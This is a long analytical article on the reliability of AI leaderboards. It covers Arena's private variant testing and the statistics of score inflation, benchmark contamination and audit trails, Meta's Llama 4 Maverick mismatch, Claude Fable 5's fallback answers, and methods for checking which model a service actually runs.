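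Wohnig and colleagues complain that only the owner of a private benchmark controls who may use it, what it contains and how it is scored. Esposito and Zhang warn that a private benchmark with hidden procedures is open to capture, meaning that the ranked companies come to shape the test. Their argument for secrecy applies only to an operator that hides its questions, explains everything else and is independent of the companies it ranks.

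Keeping a test set private may also prevent less contamination than its defenders hope. *Benchmark Contamination* (2026) distinguishes at least five kinds of contamination and finds that a private holdout deals with one of them. Some contamination arises during the run that produces a score, so nobody can certify a benchmark as clean when it is released. Whoever publishes the score is in the best position to disclose such contamination.

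### No leaderboard without an audit trail

Advocates of open evaluation start from the ordinary scientific rule that people have little reason to believe a measurement nobody else can repeat. Hugging Face's *Community Evals* (2026), the post that launched the company's dataset leaderboards, is subtitled "Because we're done trusting black-box leaderboards over the community". Anyone can submit a result, and a badge marks those that have proved reproducible. InfoQ (2026), a technology news site, found only a few early reactions, most of them favourable. One user blamed LMArena for having "incentivized the wrong thing".

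Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, argues for a different rule, "no leaderboard without an audit trail". The main example is SWE-bench Verified, a test that OpenAI introduced in August 2024. It gave models real bug reports and change requests from open-source projects and used each project's own tests to grade the fixes. Human reviewers had reviewed the tasks to remove broken ones. Developers quoted the scores in launch announcements, and vendors put them in sales decks.

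In February 2026 OpenAI told people to stop using the benchmark to judge the strongest coding models. Some of its tests rejected correct answers over a detail the task never mentioned, such as the name of a helper function, and others checked for behaviour the task had not asked for. The tasks had also been public long enough for models to have learned them. OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement, then audited its public tasks five months later, judged about 30% of them broken and withdrew the recommendation. It published that finding without identifying the broken tasks.

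Ganhotra imagines an engineering director who sees "70% on SWE-bench Verified" in a vendor's slides and reorganises a team around the model. The director has no way of knowing about any of these faults. Under Ganhotra's rule, the following would have to accompany the score:

- how people reviewed the benchmark, and what they removed;
- the requirements that the tests enforce but the tasks leave out;
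- what the publisher did to limit leakage, and how much uncertainty remains;
- a second score on the cleaner part of the benchmark, if there is one.

The second score, which counts only the sound tasks, could change a buyer's mind. Suppose a benchmark has 100 tasks, 30 of them broken, and two models each pass 70. Model A passes 60 sound tasks and 10 broken ones. Model B passes 45 sound tasks and 25 broken ones, perhaps because it had memorised the expected answers. The models tie on the headline score, but A gets 86% on the sound tasks and B gets 64%.

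Ganhotra would apply the same standard to tests that companies keep to themselves. When OpenAI launched GPT-5.5, it reported 73.1% on "Expert-SWE (Internal)", against 68.5% for the previous model. It gave no results for other developers' models and did not describe the tasks. Anthropic and Cursor, which makes a coding tool, have also announced scores from internal tests. Buyers see these numbers beside the public ones, and "no one outside these companies can check any of these numbers". Developers sometimes warn of a problem, as OpenAI did when it added a note about memorisation to its SWE-Bench Pro score for GPT-5.5, but Ganhotra points out that they keep reporting the scores.

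The rule requires less than Hugging Face's badges do. For a badge, somebody must be able to re-run the test, which generally means having the questions. An audit trail can describe a test without revealing its questions, so someone who wants to keep the questions closed could accept most of Ganhotra's list. The weakness of an audit trail is that the publisher writes it, so readers cannot easily tell what is missing.

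### Goodwill and reputation are not enough

Every reform described so far is voluntary, so an operator can later abandon it. Arena, for example, promised in 2025 to release all its leaderboard votes, but that promise no longer appears in its policy. Advocates of outside oversight think the public needs something that a company can't withdraw.

Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) argue in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* that independent evaluation of AI models "relies on the goodwill of a small group" of leading companies. Independent evaluators are neither owned nor directed by the developers whose models they test. Some work by invitation, and the developer may restrict what they report. Others work for a fee, which creates a conflict of interest. In both cases the developer sets the terms and may allow very little time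 or limited access.

The argument is mainly about testing systems for risk. Leaderboards differ in some ways, since an operator can usually buy access to a public model like any other customer. But the operator still depends on developers for early access, and at Arena developers are also paying clients, so part of the argument applies to leaderboards too.

The risk of losing its reputation and readers can deter an operator from bias only if readers can detect the bias. In *The Trust Paradox* (2026), a study of eight computer science researchers, seven knew that companies game benchmarks. The paper expresses more concern about people outside the field, who choose models for hospitals or schools from the same rankings and may lack the expertise to question them. It lists undisclosed voter demographics, conflicts of interest and unequal access to data as accountability problems.

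Supporters of this view point to other industries. The forum post *toward a better evaluations ecosystem* cites Euro NCAP, which has published independent crash-test ratings for new cars since 1997. Carmakers first attacked the programme, saying its tests were too severe for any car to earn the top rating, but a Volvo earned it five months later. Testing is voluntary, and manufacturers take part because good ratings sell cars. Reputation therefore provides much of the incentive in this example, once a body that the carmakers do not control awards the ratings.

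Others want enforcement powers. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), which deals with safety audits of developers, proposes a body to "audit the auditors" by setting standards, inspecting their work and, if necessary, revoking their credentials. Until the law provides such a body, the proposal would rely on pressure from customers, investors and insurers. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) goes furthest and asks regulators to require democratic oversight, with repeated tests tied to particular places and uses, and forums where people can contest the decisions.

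That last proposal calls the idea of one general ranking into question. Kalkar and colleagues take a position close to it. They want an evaluator's finding to apply only to a particular version of a system in a particular use, not to a model family or a brand. A model might be good for drafting emails and bad for screening job applicants, and an employer could not learn this from a single rank.

Kalkar and colleagues warn that a badly designed mandate can leave outside overseers open to capture as well. All four writers belong to the Independent AI Evaluation Foundation, which might gain work from a well-designed one.

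### Common ground

Nobody in this argument defends unpublished rules. When Singh and colleagues accused Arena of an "unstated policy" on private testing, Arena replied that it had published the rules in March 2024, not that it had a right to keep them private. Esposito and Zhang disagree with open-evaluation advocates about the test questions, but their list of procedures to disclose overlaps heavily with Ganhotra's audit trail. Most operators don't meet even this shared standard. Of the six compared earlier, only Arena and Artificial Analysis appear to keep a public log of changes.

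There is also wide agreement that a fixed public test becomes less reliable over time. Arena proposes fresh prompts, others propose secret questions, and Ganhotra wants publishers to report the degradation. Few think a score alone is enough. Arena publishes intervals, Wohnig and colleagues want separate scores for each subject, and *Benchmark Contamination* recommends that publishers write "unknown" where they do not know something.

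Arena's critics accept some private testing, and defenders of secret tests think the questions should eventually be made public. Their remaining disagreements are narrower, and evidence could help settle most of them.

### What divides them

- Does private testing inflate published scores? Arena accepts that choosing the best variant adds some luck. The dispute is over how many points it adds and how quickly new votes remove them. If the effect is tiny, the case for publishing abandoned scores loses much of its force.
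- Is the ranked model the one people can use? LMArena's argument that visitors can check a score for themselves assumes that the developer released the same model it tested.
- Do unequal votes, data and removals tilt the ranking? Reweighting may correct for the number of battles a model gets. It can't take back what a developer has learned from the extra prompts and votes.
- Can an outsider recompute a ranking, and how firm is it? Arena's claim that anyone can audit its table depends on how complete the released data is, and a table that someone has recomputed correctly may still rest on very small differences.
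- Do secret tests protect a ranking or hide its faults? The broken tasks in SWE-Bench Pro that OpenAI reported were public ones. A private test with as many bad tasks could stay in use for longer, because fewer people would be able to look. On the other hand, models would have had less chance to memorise it.
- Do payments from ranked companies affect rankings? An operator that sells services to developers has a reason to please them, and also a reason to look impartial, because a discredited ranking is worth little to its clients. Neither motive shows which one wins in practice.
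- Can results be verified without publishing the tests? If they can, the advocates of closed questions and of open evaluation have much less to argue about. Wohnig and colleagues think an operator can register a digital fingerprint of its questions in advance and reveal them later, so that outsiders can confirm that nothing changed in between.
- Who could oversee the evaluators? An overseer needs technical skill, access to the models and money that does not come with conditions. The people with the skill often work for the companies concerned, or hope to.

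## Does private testing inflate published scores?

Private testing does inflate published scores, although luck accounts for far less than the 100 points that Arena's critics reported. If a developer privately tests 27 equally good variants on Arena and releases the one with the highest rating, chance alone raises that rating by 13 to 22 points on average, depending on how many votes each variant received. That is two to three times the 7-point gap between the top two models on the text leaderboard in late November 2026. The excess shrinks as people vote on the released model, but Arena's rules do not guarantee that it disappears before Arena removes its warning label.

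### A better variant or a luckier one

Best-of-N selection can raise a published score by finding a better model as well as by luck. Developers usually finish training with several candidate versions, some better than others. If Arena's voters pick out the best one, the released model deserves its higher rating.

Luck also tends to raise the published score. Singh and colleagues prove that this bias exists whenever a developer picks the highest of two or more ratings that vary by chance. If the chance that one variant's rating falls below some value x is F(x), the chance that all N ratings fall below x is F(x)^N, which is smaller when F(x) is strictly between 0 and 1. So the highest of N ratings tends to exceed a single variant's rating. The proof shows the direction of the bias but not its size.

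### How many points luck adds

The size depends mainly on the number of votes. Take a variant that is evenly matched with its opponents. After n votes, its share of wins has a standard error (the typical size of a chance error) of 0.5/√n. With 1,000 votes, that is 1.6 percentage points. Near an even match, the Bradley–Terry formula turns each percentage point into about 7 rating points, so the rating has a standard error of 11 points. In general,

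standard error ≈ 347/√n rating points

The formula ignores ties, which reduce the error a little, and lopsided match-ups, which increase it, but it still fits Arena's own figures well. For the two leading models in mid-November, with 4,273 and 20,779 votes, it gives 95% margins of ±10.4 and ±4.7, compared with Arena's published ±10 and ±5.

Suppose a developer tests N equally good variants. On average, the highest rating will exceed the true one by the standard error times the expected maximum of N draws from a standard normal distribution. That expected maximum is 0.56 for two variants, 1.54 for ten, 2.00 for 27 and 2.25 for 50.

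| Equal variants tested | 1,000 votes each | 3,000 votes each | 10,000 votes each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 points | 4 points | 2 points |
| 10 | 17 points | 10 points | 5 points |
| 27 | 22 points | 13 points | 7 points |
| 50 | 25 points | 14 points | 8 points |

Going from 27 variants to 50 adds very little, while tripling the votes removes more than 40% of the excess.

An extra 22 points would raise a model's expected win rate against an equally rated model from 50% to 53%, which a user would hardly notice. The gain matters much more for rank. In mid-November, about 40 points separated the leader from two models whose best possible ranks were 9th and 13th, so 22 points would close about half that gap.

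The published confidence interval does not correct for selecting the best of several privately tested variants. A 95% interval should miss the true rating one time in 20. When a developer tests 27 equally good variants and publishes only the highest rating, the interval misses the true rating about half the time, almost always because the published rating is too high.

These figures describe a bad case, in which the developer chooses only by Arena rating and the variants are equally good. If the developer chose by its own internal tests, luck would inflate its Arena score less. Real differences between the variants also reduce the inflation. If the true ratings of the 27 variants had a standard deviation of 10 points, then with 1,000 votes each the winner would appear to lead the average variant by a little under 30 points, of which about 13 would be real and 16 luck. With 3,000 votes each,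 about 17 would be real and 7 luck.

### The variants seen in early 2025

Developers do not announce their private variants. To find them, Singh and colleagues collected 5,864 battles from Arena between January and March 2025, about 150 a day, and asked each anonymous model who had built it. Arena automatically excludes battles in which a model reveals its identity, so the questions did not affect the ratings. As a further precaution, the researchers voted only for ties.

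The researchers attributed 27 private variants to Meta, all in the month before it released Llama 4, and 10 to Google. Meta had another 16 on Arena's leaderboard for prompts with images, for a total of 43. Reka, a smaller company, had one. Cohere had four, which the researchers had submitted for their own experiments, and no academic lab had any.

The method is approximate because models sometimes misidentify their makers. The period also included Meta's busiest weeks, so the method may understate testing by developers that released models at other times. Still, in its reply Arena disputed the charge of special treatment but not the count for Meta.

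It is less clear whether every developer knew it could test several variants. The March 2024 policy (LMSYS, 2024) described how LMSYS would test "an unreleased model", and LMArena added the sentence allowing several variants only after the criticism. Singh and colleagues suspect that only some developers had heard before then that this was allowed.

The abandoned variants' ratings remain private, so nobody outside Arena and Meta can say how much Meta gained. Singh and colleagues note that the model Meta published reached second place. That result is consistent with luck, a genuinely good variant, or both.

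### The disputed simulation

Singh and colleagues did not have those ratings, so they simulated the gain. They assumed a family of variants with an average rating of 1,200, increased the number tested from 0 to 50, and recorded the highest rating each time. The revised paper's summary of findings gives a gain of about 100 points from 10 variants, but its main text gives about 50 points from 20. These can't both be right, because more variants should produce a larger gain. Neither the abstract nor the slides for NeurIPS 2025, the machine learning conference that accepted the paper, give a figure.

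The 100-point figure may be left over from an earlier draft, since Arena's objections also quote it. The 50-point figure is easier to believe, but luck can't explain most of it either. Picking the best of 20 variants gains 50 points only if their ratings have a standard deviation of about 27 points. Chance errors would be that large only if each variant had about 170 votes, and Arena collects at least 1,000. Most of the simulated gain must therefore come from real differences between variants, and the researchers had to assume those differences.

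Singh and colleagues would reply that real differences can mislead too. In another of their simulations, a developer with a weaker family of models but several private tries ranked above a developer with a stronger family but only one submission. This can happen without luck, because a developer that can compare its candidates on Arena will choose one that suits Arena's voters, while one that must guess may not.

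### Two copies of the same model

In March 2025, Singh and colleagues also ran a small test on Arena itself. They submitted two identical copies of Aya-Vision-8B, a Cohere model that handles images, without telling Arena they were the same. One scored 1,069 and the other 1,052, with four other models between them. The researchers used only two copies to avoid taking up too much of the volunteers' time.

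The 95% margins were roughly ±21 on both scores, so the intervals overlap heavily. Two identical models would differ by 17 points or more about one time in four. Arena therefore called the result ordinary statistical noise, and complained that the researchers had left out the margins, which appear in the revised paper. The gap is noise, but that supports the critics, because a developer with both scores could publish the 1,069 and drop the 1,052 even though the two models were the same. On average, the higher-scoring of two identical models would score about 6 points above its true rating.

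The researchers also submitted two different versions of the larger Aya-Vision-32B, both of which had done well in internal tests. The two versions scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine models between them. Equally good models would end up that far apart only about 3% of the time, so voters probably preferred one to the other. Arena defends this kind of selection, where a developer chooses the version voters prefer. But one pair can't show how far apart a developer's candidates usually score.

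### Arena's reply

Arena argued that the 100-point figure was unrelated to its platform. It said the critics had drawn random numbers from a normal distribution with a mean of 1,200 and an arbitrarily chosen variance, then plotted the highest. A larger variance would have produced a larger gain. In its own analysis, Arena found a gain of about 11 points after 50 private tests and 3,000 votes. It added that this gain falls to zero as new users vote, and that any substantial gain has to come from a better model.

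A technical note that Arena linked to, *Feedback on Figure 7*, contains more of the reasoning. Arena's researchers used real Arena data to simulate submitting many identical models, then measured the gap between the highest rating and the true one. They also cite a known mathematical law that the bias grows with the logarithm of the number of variants and falls as the number of battles rises. They argue that the critics' simulation confused real differences between variants, which a leaderboard should find, with chance errors, which disappear over time.

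Arena is right about the mix-up, and its estimate of the gain from luck is sound. The formula above gives 14 points for 50 variants at 3,000 votes, close to Arena's 11. The revised paper partly answers the complaint about method, because Singh and colleagues now describe generating battles and fitting the Bradley–Terry model to them, but they still had to assume how much the variants differ.

Arena's claim that the effect is negligible is weaker. Eleven points is more than the gap between first and second place in November, though it is small compared with 100. The technical note also assumes at least 3,000 battles per variant, while Arena now requires only 1,000 to list a model. At that minimum, the best of 50 equally strong variants would score about 25 points too high.

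### What happens to the early votes

Arena claims that fresh votes remove the bias. They would remove it as soon as the new rating appeared if Arena discarded every vote from before the release, but if it pools old and new votes, the bias shrinks gradually and never quite reaches zero.

Pooling seems much more likely. In its reply, Arena said it had been listing privately tested models after 2,000 votes, counted from the start of testing. The April 2026 policy lets Arena list a score based on pre-release votes and mark it "preliminary" until enough fresh votes arrive. The policy has no rule for removing the early votes afterwards, though Arena can choose to remove them, as it did with Claude Fable 5 in July 2026.

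With pooling, the excess falls in proportion to the early votes' share of the total. For the best of 27 equal variants, it would be:

| Votes before release | At release | After 2,000 fresh votes | After 5,000 | After 20,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 22 points | 7 points | 4 points | 1 point |
| 3,000 | 13 points | 8 points | 5 points | 2 points |

A variant with more early votes starts out closer to its true rating but loses the remaining excess more slowly. Arena is correct that the bias becomes trivial after 20,000 votes, but a model can lead the table long before then. The leader in mid-November had 4,273 votes in total and was 4 points ahead of the runner-up. If it had been the best of 27 equal variants, luck would still have accounted for 5 to 9 points of its rating. There is no evidence that it was, but readers can't rule it out because Arena does not publish how many variants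 preceded a model.

### The "preliminary" tag

Arena introduced the tag on 18 September 2025. It is an improvement because readers can now see that part of the score comes from private testing.

But the tag only warns readers. The model keeps its inflated score and rank while it carries the tag, and readers cannot tell whether the developer tried two variants or 27. By the table above, a model chosen from 27 equal variants would still score 7 or 8 points too high even after the 2,000 fresh votes in Arena's first plan.

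Arena could fix this by rating released models only on votes cast after release, but the ratings would be less precise. A model with 3,000 votes from before release and 2,000 from after has a margin of about ±10 if Arena pools them and ±15 if it uses only the later ones. The wider margin seems acceptable near the top of the table, where the pooled rating would probably be too high.

### How many hidden variants a lead can survive

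As long as Arena keeps the number of variants private, readers cannot work out how much to discount a score. *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?* (Yang and Chen, 2026) presents a method that does not need this number. It calculates how many hidden variants a developer could have tested before a published lead over a rival stopped being good evidence of a better model. If the answer is 100, the lead is safe against any plausible amount of private testing, but if it is three, a sceptic has good reason to doubt it.

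Each lead is measured in standard errors. If the developer tested only one model, a lead of 1.645 standard errors is enough to be statistically significant, because a model only as good as its rival would lead by that much just 5% of the time. If the developer picked the best of 27 variants, the lead has to be larger, by an amount that depends on how strongly the variants' scores are correlated.

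On a fixed benchmark, every variant answers the same questions. Variants built from the same base model tend to get the same ones right, so an easy set of questions raises all their scores at once. Choosing the best variant therefore raises the score only through luck that the variants do not share. A developer who tested 27 exact copies would gain nothing, because they would all get the same score. If the variants make very different mistakes, each one is close to a separate chance at a lucky score.

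Yang and Chen put numbers on this for 27 variants. They assumed a correlation of 0.5 between each variant and the rival model.

| Correlation between variants | Lead needed, in standard errors | Equivalent number of independent tries |
|---|---|---|
| 0.86 | 2.31 | 4.8 |
| 0.71 | 2.54 | 9.2 |
| 0.56 | 2.68 | 14.0 |
| 0.42 | 2.77 | 18.5 |
| No assumption (strictest correction) | 2.90 | 27 |

Depending on the correlation assumed between their scores, 27 similar variants can give a developer as much opportunity for luck as only 5 independent tries, or as many as 19. That correlation is hard to measure even when all the variants are available. Yang and Chen trained five versions of a small Qwen model and tested them on MMLU, which has 14,042 questions, and GSM8K, a set of 1,319 school maths problems. The versions had a correlation of 0.90 across all the questions, but only 0.46 between their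 scores on a leaderboard that gives the two tests equal weight. Such a leaderboard gets most of its chance variation from the smaller test, GSM8K, where the versions disagreed much more.

Even that figure depends on what is treated as random. The correlation rose to 0.92 when the researchers treated MMLU's 57 subjects, and not just the questions within them, as a random selection. Nobody outside the company can measure the correlation for a developer's private variants.

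### The audit of 394 leads

Yang and Chen applied the method to an archived version of the Open LLM Leaderboard, which Hugging Face ran for models with downloadable weights. They examined 394 cases in which a model ranked just above one from another developer. In 391 of them, the lead was less than 1.645 standard errors before any adjustment for hidden variants. The median lead was 0.17 standard errors.

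Only three leads were large enough for private testing to make a difference. The first-place model's lead of 2.61 standard errors would survive a correction for five privately tested variants but not for 20. The third-place model's lead did not survive a correction for three. The second-place model's lead survived the strictest correction, although the correlation method did not work for it because the two models were too similar. On a newer version of the leaderboard, the fourth-place model's lead of 3.01 standard errors survived every adjustment for 27 variants.

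A lead that fails this test may still be real, but the published scores are too close to establish it. Most models appear in two of the 394 cases, so the 391 failures are not independent pieces of evidence. There is also no sign that the developers on this leaderboard tested 27 variants. Yang and Chen took that number from Meta's testing on Arena.

They applied the method to Arena more briefly, using 135,632 public battles between 52 models. They found correlations close to zero between models from the same developer, so 27 variants on Arena count as nearly 27 independent tries, with almost no discount for similarity. Different visitors judge each variant on different prompts, so one variant's lucky votes don't raise the others' scores. The near-zero correlations support the simple calculation earlier in this section, which treated the variants' errors as unrelated.

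Most neighbouring models near the top of this Arena data were 0.04 to 1.4 standard errors apart, too close to tell apart statistically even without hidden variants. The gap between first and second was 2.47 standard errors, which is significant under the ordinary test but would not be if the leader were the best of 27 variants. One gap further down, of 3.9 standard errors, was significant in every test.

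The true effect could be larger than these calculations suggest for two reasons. First, the method assumes that the developer fixed its set of variants in advance. On Arena, developers receive results and conversation data from private tests, so they can build each variant in response to the last, and Yang and Chen's guarantee does not cover that. Second, standard margins leave out some sources of error, such as the choice of automated judge and the wording of prompts. Yang and Chen cite Solomon Messing (2026), who accounted for these sources and estimated a gain of 56 points from 27 variants, which better design could cut to 32. Arena's voters are people, so it is unclear how much of that estimate applies to its text leaderboard.

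### Inflated winners without private testing

Some inflation at the top would remain even if private testing ended, because the top score on a leaderboard is the highest of many noisy scores. Statisticians call this inflation the winner's curse. Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues measured it on 14 fixed benchmarks in *SOTA or Luck?* (2026).

They repeatedly drew a smaller random set of tasks from each benchmark, ranked all the models on it, and recorded how much higher the winner scored on that set than on the full benchmark. Then they scaled this excess to estimate what it would be at the benchmark's full size. By this estimate, the top scores were too high by 0.09 to 3.86 percentage points, and by more than one point on seven of the 14 benchmarks.

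Two models shared first place on SWE-bench Verified, the coding test that OpenAI later advised against, by solving 79.2% of its 500 tasks. Xu and colleagues estimate the models' true score at about 78.3%. That 0.9-point correction is larger than seven of the 13 increases in the benchmark's record score in 2025.

To check the method, the researchers used half of each benchmark's tasks to choose a winner and the other half to score it again. The average error in the first-place score was 2.38 points before their correction and 0.73 after it.

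If Arena published every private variant's score, as Singh and colleagues want, readers could see how many variants each developer had tried and discount its best score accordingly. The top score on the leaderboard would still be too high on average, because luck helps determine which model ranks first (the winner's curse). Private testing adds to this inflation and favors developers with many variants, who get more chances at a lucky score than their rivals. An operator can remove the luck in both the ranking and the choice of variant by scoring the winner again on fresh votes or questions, without publishing any abandoned scores.

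## Is the ranked model the one people can use?

A developer can put one version of a model on a leaderboard and release another. Meta did this with Llama 4 in April 2025, and Arena has since tightened its rules. The mismatches in 2026 are mostly less blatant: the model's listed name is correct, but its score applies to only one effort setting, or to a service in which a second model answers some of the questions. When a developer keeps the weights secret, outsiders mostly have to trust the developer that the ranked and released models are the same.

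### Llama 4 Maverick on Arena

In early April 2025, Meta released two Llama 4 models with open weights, Scout and the larger Maverick. Meta reported an Arena rating of 1,417 for Maverick, just behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and ahead of OpenAI's GPT-4o. Maverick, which anyone could download, appeared to have almost caught up with the best closed models.

The announcement credited that score to an "experimental chat version". The Verge's *Meta got caught gaming AI benchmarks* (2025) reports that researchers then found in Meta's documentation that this version was optimised "for conversationality" and was not the publicly available one. The wording was easy to miss, and Willison's *Initial impressions of Llama 4* at first attributed the second place to the released model, then added a correction. Willison later told The Verge, "I can't even use the model that they got a high score on."

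Two days after the release, Arena criticised Meta for not making the customisation clear. It published more than 2,000 of the battles, with prompts, replies and votes, and began testing the released weights under their own name. The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) describes the experimental version's replies as consistently longer and more heavily formatted, with frequent emoticons. Arena also offered a ranking with "style control", which tries to separate a reply's content from its length and formatting. On that ranking the experimental Maverick came fifth instead of second, so presentation explains some of its success, but probably not all.

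By 12 April the released Maverick was in 32nd place. The drop of 30 places may exaggerate the difference in quality, since The Decoder notes that neighbouring scores were often very close and that the older Qwen 2.5 ranked above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a widely used model. Private testing produces lucky scores, and Singh and colleagues found that Meta had tested 27 private variants before the launch. New votes gradually correct for that luck, but another 20,000 votes on the experimental Maverick would only have given a more precise score for a model that was not the one released.

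### What Meta and its former chief scientist said

A Meta spokesperson, Ashley Gabriel, told The Verge that the company experiments with "all types of custom variants" and that this one "also performs well on LMArena". The Verge adds that Arena's rules did not explicitly forbid submitting such a variant. Ahmad Al-Dahle, who led generative AI at Meta, denied a separate rumour that Meta had trained the models on test questions, and attributed the uneven quality people were seeing to services that were still adjusting their Llama 4 set-ups.

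A few weeks later, Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, was blunter in a podcast interview quoted by Willison (2025). He said it had been "relatively easy" to tune a version of Maverick that could be "way at the top", and that the released model had "no tuning for that at all". He meant this as a reason to distrust Arena, and pointed out that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, "a great model", was not near the top either. The criticism is fair, but it is also an admission that the score of 1,417 in Meta's own announcement was a poor guide to the model people were downloading.

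Yann LeCun went further in a January 2026 Financial Times interview about stepping down as Meta's chief AI scientist. Slashdot's *'Results Were Fudged'* quotes him as saying that the results were "fudged a little bit". By his account, the team raised its scores by running some tests on one model and some on another. This suggests that the substitution went beyond Arena, but it does not support the separate rumour about training on test questions. LeCun's account may well be second-hand, since The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do* reports that he claims to have had almost no part in Meta's language models since the first Llama. He was also leaving on poor terms with the people then running those models.

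### Effort settings and agent software

Many current models let customers set how much the model reasons before answering. More reasoning costs more and usually gives better answers, so a score applies to a model at a particular setting. Arena puts the setting in the model's name. In July 2026 it added Claude Opus 5 to several leaderboards twice, as "high" and as "max", and renamed its Kimi K3 entry for agent tasks to show that the model ran at the maximum setting.

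Labelling helps only partly, because Arena doesn't list every model at every setting. Its changelog up to late October 2026 records GPT-6 Astra on seven leaderboards, always at maximum effort. Someone who runs Astra at a cheaper setting can see that the score is for a different setting but can't look up a score for their own.

The software around a model also matters. A coding model works inside a program, often called a harness, that shows it files, runs its commands and controls how much of the output it sees. On 10 July 2026 Arena listed GPT-5.6 Sol on its coding leaderboard with the label "codex-harness", after OpenAI's coding tool, and three weeks later it listed the same model at the same effort without the label. Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks, scores the model and harness together, for example Claude Opus 4.8 in Claude Code. That is accurate, but for a developer who uses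 Opus 4.8 in another tool, the score is less informative than it seems.

A chat app normally gives its model a system prompt that API customers don't get, so the same model can behave differently in the app and through the API. Arena's policy no longer mentions system prompts, so readers can't tell whether a ranked model had one.

### Claude Fable 5, with some answers from Opus 4.8

In June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a public version of its restricted model Mythos 5. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article published by DeepLearning.AI, automatic filters checked each prompt for questions about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, or AI engineering, and flagged prompts never reached Fable 5. In Anthropic's own apps, the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answered them instead. API customers got a refusal unless they had switched on an option to retry the prompt with Opus 4.8.

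Operators therefore had to decide whose answers to count, and they decided differently.

| Evaluator | What it did with flagged prompts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis | Counted Opus 4.8's answers, on about 8% of tasks | First place, with 64.9 on the version of its index then in use |
| Vals AI | Published two scores | 75.14% on the Vals Index with Opus 4.8's answers, 74.92% with refusals marked wrong |
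| Agents' Last Exam | Separated the tasks by which model worked on them | 22.8% where Fable 5 worked alone, 17.6% where Opus 4.8 took over |
| ARC Prize Foundation | Did not run its verified tests, because Anthropic would keep the questions for 30 days | None |

The two Vals AI totals are very close, but the choice mattered on single subjects. On GPQA Diamond, the science test, Fable 5 came second with 93.18% when the fallback was used, and 94th with 55.56% when refusals were marked wrong. If both figures come from the same run, Opus 4.8 correctly answered about 38% of the questions, and those answers counted towards Fable 5's second place.

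There is a decent argument for the blended score, since it measures what a customer who turns on the fallback gets, while a score for Fable 5 without its filters would describe something the public couldn't buy. But readers then compare a service made of two models with the single models in the other rows of the table. A developer could also, in principle, raise its score by sending hard questions to a better model under the same name, although here the second model was weaker and the blend gained only by avoiding refusals. Publishing both scores, as Vals AI did, answers most of these objections. This takes some work, because Claude Code recorded each switch in a separate log and not in the reply, so evaluators had to search the logs to find out which model had answered.

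Even a pair of scores goes out of date when the developer adjusts its filters, and Anthropic soon did.

### Arena's cut-off of 1 July

On 12 July 2026, Arena decided to count only those Fable 5 votes cast from 1 July onwards. It gave no explanation, but the dates suggest that the reason was the model's return on 1 July with a new filter. *Anthropic's Fable 5 is back, and that's no fairy tale* (Schenck, 2026) recounts that Anthropic had to withdraw the model in June because of a US export-control directive. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reports that the filter blocks the jailbreak (a way round the safeguards) that prompted the directive in more than 99% of cases. Arena (2026) announced on 1 July that Fable 5 was open for voting again.

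So the June votes probably concerned a service that no longer existed, and dropping them was sensible. That doesn't explain why Arena reset the scores for coding, vision, documents and search but did not mention the text leaderboard or Agent Arena, where Fable 5 was also back. A stricter filter may rarely affect ordinary chat, or Arena may have had some other reason, but the changelog doesn't give one.

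### The same weights on different servers

Open weights don't guarantee that everyone gets the same model either. Most people who use an open-weight model rent it from a hosting company, and hosts cut corners to save money. They may store the weights at lower precision, limit the length of replies or incorrectly pass on the model's requests to other software.

In August 2026 Artificial Analysis (2026) began comparing hosts' services with the official weights, which it runs on its own machines as a reference. It gives both the same three tests and reports each host's results as a percentage of the reference. On GLM-5.2, the hosts with the tightest caps scored half the reference or less on a set of hard reasoning questions, because the model reached the cap before it had finished reasoning. Some hosts of gpt-oss-120b scored 22% on a test of tool use, where the reference scored 37%. That is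 59% of the reference, so a host that matched it on the other two tests would get an overall score of (59 + 100 + 100) / 3 = 86%. Most hosts of DeepSeek V4 Pro were statistically level with the reference.

A leaderboard score for an open-weight model depends partly on whose server the operator used. Arena has been inconsistent about showing which host it used. In September 2025 it gave separate names to versions of the image model Seedream 4 run by the hosting company fal.ai. In August 2026 it moved the scores of two Cosmos3 image models from fal.ai to the developer's own service and recorded the switch in the changelog.

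Services can also change while their names stay the same. In March 2026 Arena added a date to the name of an older version of xAI's grok-imagine-image and gave the undated name to the latest version. Anyone who had cited the undated name in February was then referring to a different model. Dated names help, as long as the developer says when it has changed something. Artificial Analysis' *Endpoint Accuracy Index v1.1 Methodology* warns that its results are dated snapshots because hosts keep changing their set-ups.

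### Arena's identity rules

Arena relies on three rules to keep a ranked model and its public version the same: written confirmation from the developer, removal on a mismatch, and at least 30 days of access. The written confirmation comes closest to a response to Llama 4, but it covers only the early-launch route, not models that Arena tests anonymously and the developer then releases in the ordinary way. The policy also doesn't explain how Arena would discover a mismatch or commit Arena to publishing the confirmations.

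The experimental Maverick would not qualify for the leaderboard today, since a listed model must be available to the public in some form. But a developer could satisfy this rule by offering a voter-tuned version in its chat app, and still release plainer weights under nearly the same name. Only the label on the leaderboard would then show people who download the weights that they have a different model.

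It is unclear how strictly Arena applies the 30-day rule. Fable 5 went offline within three weeks of its launch, which is grounds for removal under the October 2026 wording. Arena's June changelog records no removal, though Arena keeps its list of retired models elsewhere. Anthropic had withdrawn the model because of a government order, so leniency would have been understandable.

### What an outsider can test

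If a model's weights are open, an outsider can check whether a service is running it without the provider's help. *API-TAIL* (2026) needs only the text of the service's replies and the weights, which the outsider uses to calculate how surprising each reply would be if the claimed model had written it. Legitimate choices, such as a different temperature or system prompt, shift all the replies together, while a substitute model produces individual replies that remain surprising at any temperature. On 26 honest services, the test raised a false alarm at most 6.9% of the time. When a provider secretly answered one request in ten with another model, the test caught the substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 set-ups.

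*AgentProv* (2026) examines a model's actions instead of its text. It puts the model in a fixed set of situations, records which software tool the model chooses in each, and compares those choices with a trusted copy's. Rewording the prompt seldom changes the choice of tool, so the pattern is harder to disturb by accident.

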